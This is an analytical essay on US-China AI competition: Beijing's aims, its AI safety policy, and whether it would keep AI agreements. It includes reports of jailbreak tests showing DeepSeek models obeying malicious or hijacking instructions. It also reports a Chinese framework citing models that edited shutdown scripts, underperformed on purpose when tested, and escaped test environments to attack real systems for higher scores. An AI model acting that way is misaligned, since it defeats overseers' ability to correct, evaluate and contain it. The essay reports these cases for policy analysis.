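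Even if Americans invented the story, it could still be true, so its origin settles nothing about China. The critics' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on one another's work. Transformer's article uses a paper that its author is writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite that paper, his chapter and Lovely's article. Luong's paper is a better check, because she works for the commission that proposed the Manhattan Project for AGI. She calls the two countries "locked in a contest" over AI, yet she describes a Chinese strategy that relies on widespread use and steady improvement instead of a single breakthrough model.

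Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear of a self-fulfilling story has some support. Triolo's reading of the 2025 session implies that American talk of racing to AGI had alarmed the Politburo. A participant at a Shanghai conference that summer told Samm Sacks of New America that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, had made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to argue their case. Neither account shows that Beijing changed its policy as a result.

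### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Chinese companies have become more ambitious. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, though the Bloomberg headline they cite says only that AGI had become its primary objective. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, telling the company's annual cloud conference that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. In October NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues cite this report as a counterpoint to their own conclusion.

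Company leaders have commercial reasons for such talk, which attracts investors and engineers, as it does in California. Their budgets are also much smaller than their ambitions. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Treating Alibaba's goal as Beijing's would repeat the USCC's 2024 mistake of attributing the aims of Chinese companies to "China". But the government has let these executives announce their goal openly, which fits Costigan's view that officials tacitly support it.

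The government's language has changed less. Xi wanted "superiority" in 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan added half a sentence on general AI in 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that this is the first five-year plan since the current style of AI became popular and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. A new reference to general AI was therefore likely even if Beijing's priorities had stayed the same.

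### From leading in AI to dominating other states

Nothing in the plans or speeches describes using AI to rule other countries. The State Council linked AI to national security and to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", the Party's phrase for restoring China's strength and standing. Both aims would fit a government that wanted safety and respect or one that wanted supremacy.

The documents give better evidence of a wish for influence than of a bid for dominance through AGI. In 2025 Xi called AI an "international public good", promised to help developing countries build their technical capacity, and urged governments to agree early on global rules and standards. The offer may be sincere, but it would also help Chinese companies. GMF reads the 15th Five-Year Plan as a way to turn new technology into growth and "geopolitical leverage". Luong warns that the United States could lose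 the ability to set the technical standards for AI because of cheap, open Chinese models. Such leverage can harm a smaller country that depends on Chinese systems, but it falls far short of the military supremacy Aschenbrenner's essay describes.

The 2017 plan is more explicit about control at home. It expresses the hope that AI will detect changes in group psychology promptly and play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. Like the surveillance in Xinjiang, this is evidence about domestic rule, not about aims abroad.

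The American plan to achieve "global dominance" in AI uses stronger language than China's goal of "world-leading" AI. Most readers in Washington would say that their own government means markets and technical leadership. The Chinese goal should be read the same way unless other evidence shows a plan to dominate other states.

### How strong the evidence is

| Claim about Beijing | Best support | Main weakness | Strength |
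|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to lead the AI industry | The 2017 plan, Xi's remarks in 2025, the 15th Five-Year Plan | Few; translations differ over how far ahead China means to be | Strong |
| Wants AI for its armed forces | The 2019 white paper, the 15th Five-Year Plan, military contracts | Many armies want the same | Strong |
| Is racing to AGI or superintelligence | Company goals, research on several routes to general AI, half a sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan | No pooled computing power, no deadline, much lower spending than in the United States | Weak for a race, moderate for a long-term interest |
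| Would use a lead in AI to dominate other states | The threat to Taiwan, the search for leverage through technology | No document or conduct concerning AI shows a wider plan | Weak beyond Taiwan |

Secrecy makes these judgements less certain, especially those about the race. A hidden programme on the American model would need a very large number of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best engineers. Foreign analysts would probably notice some of this. Chinese labs would also have reason to stop publishing their best models. In March 2026 Luong found that the leading labs still published openly, with some exceptions. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max closed, though possibly for commercial reasons. Chinese buyers can also acquire advanced chips abroad without much publicity, as shown by the shell companies that Amodei and Pottinger described. Research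 on brain-inspired AI might need fewer chips, and a military institute could hide it more easily.

The public record of the leaders' discussions is also thin. ChinaTalk notes that the Politburo does not release the slides from its study sessions. Xinhua summarised Xi's remarks in 2025, but it mentioned Zheng's lecture and suggestions and the Politburo members' discussion without describing their content. American intelligence agencies may know more than they can publish.

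Better intelligence on the Party might still not show what Beijing would do with a lead in AGI, because Xi and his colleagues may not have decided how they would use a superintelligence that nobody has built. Whoever leads the Party when one exists may also decide differently.

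## Is Beijing indifferent to AI safety?

When race advocates say that Beijing neglects AI safety, they are usually arguing about something else, such as a Californian bill or the size of the American lead. The charge needs its own examination because a government that did not want to dominate anyone could still endanger its neighbours by being careless with AI.

### Where the charge comes from

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness refers to "less caution" in a bracketed conditional about a China that has stolen an AI system able to do AI research. He counts both "good caution" and unreasonable regulation as caution, so a government could meet his condition just by removing unreasonable regulation. He offers no evidence that Beijing would take less care. He also expects Americans in a tight race to go "no holds barred", so by his account a close race would make both sides reckless.

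Opponents of American AI laws made a related claim when they warned that rules such as California's SB 1047 would hand China the lead. Strictly, this argument requires only that China keep developing AI while Americans comply with new rules. But it assumes that Chinese companies face lighter regulation, which was wrong for public chatbots. China had binding national rules for them from August 2023, and the United States had none. Lovely pointed out in Obsolete that Matt Sheehan had described Beijing as "leading the way in AI regulation", and that Anthropic's policy chief had acknowledged the same.

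Amodei agreed with that warning while describing a dilemma. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a two-year American lead would let the United States spend perhaps six months making its systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would dominate it.

In the same interview, Amodei gave the closest thing to direct evidence about Chinese officials. He knew of American efforts to send a delegation to discuss AI safety, and his understanding was that "there wasn't that much interest from the Chinese side". He made clear that this was second-hand, since he had not taken part, and said he hoped the Chinese would become more interested. If Chinese officials were unmoved in 2024, they were responding to arguments for catastrophic risk that Amodei himself said were nowhere near strong enough to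 make two competing superpowers pause.

### The Geneva talks

He was probably referring to the delegation that met Chinese officials in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed at their California summit the previous November to hold talks on AI. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. A foreign ministry department head led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the cyberspace regulator.

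The two governments issued short, separate summaries instead of a joint statement. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive. It said the Americans had stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and had complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive. It said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

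This record gives Amodei some support. Chinese officials, led by a diplomat, spent part of a rare meeting on AI risk protesting the restrictions, which could well have disappointed Americans who came to discuss dangerous models. But the Americans raised a grievance too, and a government can resent export controls and still worry about losing control of AI. Neither summary describes how the Chinese responded on any particular danger.

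A lack of interest in talking to Washington would also be weak evidence that Beijing doesn't care about safety. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, covers a speech that Ding Xuexiang gave at Davos in January 2025, a few weeks before Amodei's interview. Ding is one of the Party's seven top leaders and its senior official for science and technology. He called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and compared developing AI without safeguards to driving on a motorway with faulty brakes. He said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". In May 2025 Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI with Britain, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* noted that AI safety was on the US-China agenda again by the time of Trump's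 visit to Beijing in May 2026.

### What the tests of Chinese models measure

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic accepts that more and more people in Chinese labs and policy circles worry about AI risk, but argues that Chinese labs still fall short of American practice. It says that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds that a DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests in a test where American models complied with 8 per cent.

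The 3 in 13 is a count of publications, so a lab that tested its models without publishing the results would be among the other ten. Some testing in China is partly hidden. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it has kept most of the models anonymous, as Ding notes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This secrecy is a fault because outsiders cannot check the work or warn users, but it is different from not testing.

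The 94 per cent comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. NIST's release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. In one comparison, CAISI sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety training. In a separate test, software agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that steered them away from the user's task.

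The 94 per cent therefore measures how easily a determined user can get past the model's safeguards, not how often the model helps someone who simply asks for something harmful. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights rather than through the companies' services. CAISI could not have done this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so it may have compared DeepSeek models without the company's filters with American models that still had theirs. This is a weak defence of DeepSeek in practice, because anyone can download its weights and run them without filters.

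CAISI also had a political brief. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, it had to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results as a test of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to repeat the work, although hostile questions would hardly explain a gap of 86 points.

Later results are less one-sided. In 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, and called its safeguards mixed. The model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. CAISI added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well it resists clever prompts. Anthropic cites an April 2026 assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons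 of mass destruction far more often than leading American models.

All these figures describe what companies do. DeepSeek's engineers may have skipped safety training because it costs money or because nobody made them do it, and the test doesn't show which. Voluntary promises are also an imperfect guide to practice. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and that none of the Chinese signatories of an earlier international pledge made in Seoul had fulfilled it. It describes compliance with the Seoul pledge as patchy worldwide. A commenter called the article highly misleading and said that DeepSeek and others had explained in July 2025 how they were carrying out the December commitments.

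The figures do suggest that Beijing considered testing for weapons risks less urgent than testing for political content. It can make companies test their models and publish the results, since it already makes them test chatbots for political content, but it had left tests for weapons risks largely to the companies.

### Two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who speaks of AI safety may mean preventing a system from escaping human control, protecting a network from hackers, or stopping a chatbot from criticising Xi Jinping. Readers who meet the word in translation may mistake a censorship rule for a precaution against catastrophe, or dismiss a real warning about catastrophe as censorship.

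The binding rules mostly concern control of information. China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of state power. They also cover privacy, discrimination and intellectual property, but not models that deceive their makers or copy themselves. The banks of test questions that the USCC described come from the standards that implement these rules.

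CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models. Their defences against a jailbreak were also close to useless. Rules that punish political mistakes and leave companies to handle other dangers would tend to produce both results, although Chinese training data could explain the Party narratives without any rule.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns those seeking common ground that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For a Chinese dissident, a chatbot that fully complies with the rules is part of the danger. This is a serious objection to treating Chinese regulation as proof of responsibility, but it applies more to the binding rules than to what the state has published about catastrophic risks since 2024.

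### What the Party and the state have published

In July 2024, two months after Geneva, the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually sets economic policy for years ahead. Its decision called for an "AI safety supervision system". The phrase appears in a passage on public safety, near clauses on food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the decision does not specify which AI risks it covers. Sheehan, whom Obsolete quoted, called it "the clearest indication we've seen" that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. He was right about the document's rank, since only a Party congress carries more authority. But the clause is thin evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because it is undefined and would also cover censorship.

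The official risk frameworks are much more specific. TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issues them under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces their wording from year to year. In September 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, competing with humans for control. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

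In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus on 'information content'". The drafters evidently thought they could pursue both kinds of safety.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is the most concrete. It was published on 14 September, days before Xi was due to visit Washington. Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. It describes models that reportedly edited the shutdown script to avoid being shut down, and models that underperformed on purpose once they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment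 and attacked real systems to raise their scores, apparently a reference to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face that July. It calls for research into agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

The same document also contains plenty of politics. The drafters list the risk that attackers could make models output "illegal information", which in China includes banned political speech. Under supply-chain safety, they accuse "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off the world's supply of chips and software. Given the publication date, they may have been writing partly for Washington. But the warning about AI competing with humans for control goes back two years, to a document aimed mainly at Chinese industry.

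| Document or rule | Force | Safety as political control | Catastrophe or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding on public services | Central | Absent |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Instruction to Party and state | Possible but unstated | Possible but unstated |
| Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0, September 2024 and 2025 | Not binding | Present | Explicit, and stronger in 2025 |
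| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy for developers | Not the main concern | Explicit for agents: "operational loss of control" |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Not binding | Present | Explicit, with examples |

Xi said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real production systems. The claim that Chinese leaders do not recognise the risk may have been defensible in 2023, but by late 2026 it contradicts their repeated public statements.

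### From warnings to rules

A better-founded criticism is that Beijing has written about catastrophic risk far more than it has acted on it. Elmgren and colleagues report that many observers expected a testing agency after the Third Plenum, but the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared instead in February 2025. It was a network of existing institutions that in October 2025 had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and it served mostly as China's voice in discussions abroad. The researchers conclude that frontier safety is secondary to development and growth in Chinese policy, although they credit the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab with publishing serious tests for frontier risks.

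Chinese laws and standards support the same conclusion. China's first national standards on AI security, which Concordia AI covered in 2025, addressed current harms but not emerging frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that an AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no binding duties for developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after its rules on generative AI, the regulator did not rush into new binding law and relied on yearly frameworks to keep its influence. The 2026 framework says development and safety deserve equal weight, but in the same sentence calls AI innovation the "first priority".

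Some of this began to change in 2026. In February CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Under the May guidelines on agents, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and final decisions should rest with the user. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. His company works with Chinese institutions on AI safety and has an interest in showing progress, but it will be easy to check whether the standard takes effect and whether it covers loss of control or only data leaks and faulty tools.

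Chinese officials may also hold back because they think the problem is manageable. Reuters found that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology with risks that standards and state oversight can contain. That is a different failing from indifference, and possibly a more dangerous one if AI proves harder to control than they expect. It would also give outsiders a chance to persuade them, since new evidence can change officials' estimates of a danger they already take seriously.

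Washington does not do clearly better than Beijing on the same test, because if a lack of rules against catastrophe proves that a government doesn't care, neither government cares. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026, according to The Straits Times, Trump brushed off talk of AI doom to protect the American lead over China. Yet his government kept CAISI running and told it to assess American systems as well as Chinese ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks. American labs publish more safety tests than Chinese ones, but no federal law requires them to.

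## Would Beijing break an AI agreement?

A government can take the dangers of AI seriously and still cheat on a treaty about them. Race advocates give two reasons to expect this of Beijing and seldom distinguish them. One is that a lead in AI would be so valuable that any government would cheat to get it. The other is that the Party in particular doesn't keep its promises. Negotiators can respond to the first problem with inspections, penalties or a narrower deal, but if the second reason is right, they should expect little from any agreement Xi signs.

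### The temptation to break out

Aschenbrenner's argument relies on the temptation any government would have to cheat. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he compares two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. He calls that arrangement stable, because a side that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained very little while the other could still destroy it in return. If both had instead promised to keep no warheads, a government that hid fifty could have dictated terms to everyone else. He also thinks limits tend to fail when technology is changing quickly, and gives the naval limits agreed after the First World War as an example.

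He thinks AI resembles a world without nuclear warheads, at least in a tight race and in the early phase around superintelligence, when a secret head start of a few months could be decisive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that an AI agreement would not hold depends on two premises: that a lead of a few months would be decisive, and that nobody would notice the cheating in time. If armies take years to absorb new AI, as Jeffrey Ding's history of electricity suggests, a country that cheated would gain little, much as the Soviet Union would have gained little from a few hundred extra warheads. The second premise is doubtful if a crash programme needs the 100-gigawatt cluster Aschenbrenner predicts, because foreign satellites would spot it long before it was finished. His best reply is that cheating might not require a new cluster. A country could steal a finished model and run it in its existing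 data centres, or find a better algorithm, which satellites could not detect.

Nothing in the footnote is about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racing view in a payoff table whose players are Agent A and Agent B, and racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does. The United States has far more advanced chips, so it would probably find it easier than China to break out of an agreement. A Chinese official who accepted Aschenbrenner's argument would have at least as much reason as an American official to refuse a treaty.

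Aschenbrenner also asks in passing how the climate treaties have gone, since climate seems to him a much easier problem. They have gone badly in many respects, but for a different reason. A country that burns more coal than it promised saves some money and spreads the damage across everyone, but it doesn't gain the power to dominate other countries.

### A deal offered after victory

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal, including a promise of non-interference, after an American victory. He expects that Beijing would sign because it knew it had lost, and that American power, not trust, would hold it to the terms. He must therefore think that Washington can bargain with the Party, and that the Party neither breaks agreements out of habit nor wants dominance at any price. His objection to an early treaty is about timing and leverage, not whether the Party keeps its word.

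China would be the side that had to trust the other, because after losing the race it could not make Washington keep its promise of non-interference. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that Amodei's talk of an "eternal 1991" already gives Beijing and Moscow reason to worry about their security.

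Aschenbrenner cites a nuclear precedent. The United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation, and he calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". But the United States had already tried to set terms in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. Under its Baruch Plan, it would give up its weapons after an international authority had taken control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States later drafted the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviets, who by then had a large arsenal. China joined in 1992, almost 30 years after its first test. So the regime Aschenbrenner admires came out of bargaining between armed rivals, which is closer to the early treaty he calls fanciful. He could answer that the American monopoly was never decisive in his sense, because the Soviets could catch up, while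 the loser of a race to superintelligence could not.

An offer made only once victory is certain could also come after the most dangerous months. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer partly to prevent last-ditch attacks on Western projects, but Beijing might see an American victory coming before Washington was sure of it. Katzke and Futerman expect any such attack to come before the project is complete.

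### What Amodei said about China's word

Amodei commented on China's record of keeping commitments, but only on climate. In the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider said that the only happy precedent he could find for cooperation was Xi's decision to care about climate change, and added that solar panels have little military use. Amodei replied that, as he understood it, China "hasn't always kept its commitments here", and described the record as "some mix of yes and no". He gave no example, and went on to say that AI companies also differ in how well they follow their voluntary safety policies.

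Most of his doubt came from the lack of any common law over the two governments, which he called a "Hobbesian international anarchy". That problem applies to American promises as much as to Chinese ones. He was less dismissive than Aschenbrenner. He could imagine treaties or shared goals making things 10 per cent safer, and thought that "we should absolutely seize that 10%".

Apart from climate, neither that exchange nor Aschenbrenner's chapter mentions a promise that Beijing broke. Aschenbrenner lists the crushing of Hong Kong, but only as an example of repression. He could have added that in 2017 China's foreign ministry said the treaty with Britain protecting the city's freedoms was a historical document with no practical significance. This is probably the strongest example supporting the argument from character, although Beijing regards Hong Kong as an internal matter.

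### Three promises and the American record

The closest precedent for an AI agreement is a promise about hacking. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. The following June, the security firm FireEye reported that Chinese hacking of companies had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It gave several reasons for the fall, including Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure, such as the indictment of five Chinese officers.

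The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he thought it had reduced the number of attacks. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated. The evidence comes mainly from the American government and from security firms that sell protection against hackers, but it is detailed, and Beijing has offered little besides denials. Most likely, Beijing honoured the agreement in part for a year or two, while Washington was threatening sanctions, and then stopped. The agreement had no inspectors and no agreed way of settling disputes about who was behind an attack.

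Amodei's "mix of yes and no" is about right for China's record on climate promises. China promised in 2009 to cut the carbon it emits per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent by 2020, and by its own figures it did slightly better. It met its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity in 2024. But in 2021 Xi promised to control coal power strictly, and officials then approved more than 100 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2022 and again in 2023. Independent analysts also found China well behind its goal of cutting carbon intensity by 18 per cent between 2021 and 2025. China did best where the promise suited its industry, since it makes most of the world's solar panels. Its climate record is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would keep a promise that required it to give up an advantage.

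The United States has been less consistent on climate agreements. It signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. It left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021, and left again in January 2026.

In trade, the clearest broken promise is the "Phase One" deal of January 2020, in which China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, calculated that it bought less than 60 per cent of the agreed total and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and Boeing's problems explain some of the shortfall, since the deal included aircraft, and economists had called the target unrealistic from the start. Washington kept most of its tariffs.

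The trade truce in force in 2026 has held up better. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two governments had extended it to 10 January 2027. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated strongly by bringing back its controls on rare earths, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that this would have wrecked the truce. Xi instead gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, apparently hoping to stop further restrictions. A few days of restraint prove little about the Party's character, but they suggest that it will keep an agreement it finds useful even when it is angry.

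Washington's record on arms agreements includes several departures:

- It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002.
- In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. China was a party to that deal, so Beijing saw this at first hand.
- In 2019 it left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia, with good evidence, of breaking it.

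Withdrawing openly is different from cheating in secret because it gives the other side time to prepare. The missile treaties, for example, allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice. Chinese lapses are harder to deal with because Beijing tends to deny them. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, a lawful American withdrawal would do nearly as much damage to China as a secret breach. Beijing also has to consider that a new American president might reject what the last one signed.

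### What the two governments have agreed about AI

The United States and China agreed on nothing specific at their Geneva talks in May 2024. They made their first concrete commitment on AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their written accounts of the meeting.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 put AI back on the agenda, but its most visible result was a Board of Trade. AI talks then became part of the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had held "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during economic and trade consultations.

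Xi visited Washington that week. He and Trump agreed on 25 September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. Chinese reports call it simply a dialogue on AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

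Beijing was slow to name a date for the first meeting of the US-China AI dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, when it would be and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The two sides later settled on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That article counts the September talks, which Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led, as the first round. As of 21 November, the November meeting had not yet taken place.

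Bessent said earlier in November that the dialogue would cover shared testing methods and a direct line for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agenda is modest and practical, but the same officials handle tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the safety talks.

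After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people must take part in any major military decision that uses AI, but that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

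VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The Chinese version is vaguer. In the state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His quoted remark doesn't mention the military. If a Chinese commander later let an AI system launch an attack, Washington would be accusing Beijing of breaking a promise that only Americans had described in public.

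Still, Beijing has been willing to talk. Between September and November 2026, Xi discussed AI with Trump twice and his officials prepared a further round, even though Washington tightened its chip rules during that period. This suggests that the Party has some interest in agreements on AI. It doesn't show that the Party would accept one that required concessions, because the two governments have so far asked very little of each other.

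### Which promises can an outsider check?

An agreement depends more on trust when cheating would gain more and be harder for the other side to detect. The table gives rough judgements of this for the commitments above and for the limit on training that treaty supporters usually want.

| Commitment | What a cheat would gain | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Little | It would know as soon as a call went unanswered |
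| Sharing test methods | Little | It could run the tests itself |
| Human control over nuclear use | Perhaps a faster launch in a crisis | Almost no way |
| People involved in major military operations | Speed in battle | Almost no way, and nobody has defined "major" |
| A limit on the largest training runs | Possibly a decisive lead | Satellites, electricity use, chip records and inspections, with gaps |

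The channel needs the least trust, but either side can ignore it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart, and an AI incident could unfold much faster than that one did.

Promises about human control depend almost wholly on each government's good faith, since neither would let foreigners inspect its command systems. Leaders do have a reason to keep such promises, because few want a machine to start a nuclear war. But Rendall and colleagues recall the Soviet "dead hand" system and suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could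 come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The dispute over treaties is mostly about limits on training. Katzke and Futerman think governments could verify these limits. They argue that inspections have worked in the past when the banned project looked different from civilian activity and was not tied to the rest of the economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. This is doubtful, because companies can use the same chips and data centres to train a dangerous model or to run a customer service chatbot. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Experts also disagree about how capable a given model is, so even honest inspectors might not know whether a country had exceeded a limit.

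Counting chips is a more promising way to verify an agreement. Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls were never going to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, some of them smuggled. But a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and purchases on that scale are hard to hide. Inspectors could also police a treaty by looking for such purchases, though this would help them less as China made more of its own chips.

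Inspections could also reveal commercial or military secrets, because a government can only prove that it isn't training a forbidden model by letting outsiders see something of what its data centres are doing. Americans who believe that China steals AI technology would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors, and Beijing would be just as reluctant to admit American ones.

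## Does the case for racing depend on these claims?

Washington has to choose an AI policy even if it never gets inspectors into Chinese data centres and never learns what Xi wants. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, can be used to estimate how much that choice depends on his intentions. A model with four scores and one probability is enough for a rough answer.

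### Four outcomes and one probability

Suppose the United States and China can each race to build superintelligence or hold back from it while continuing with ordinary AI. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for the United States.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The US races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint scores highest because nobody risks an accident or a war. If only the United States races, it gains a lead but runs some of those risks. If both race, the risks grow and neither side can count on a lead. The United States does worst if it holds back alone, because China then gets superintelligence first.

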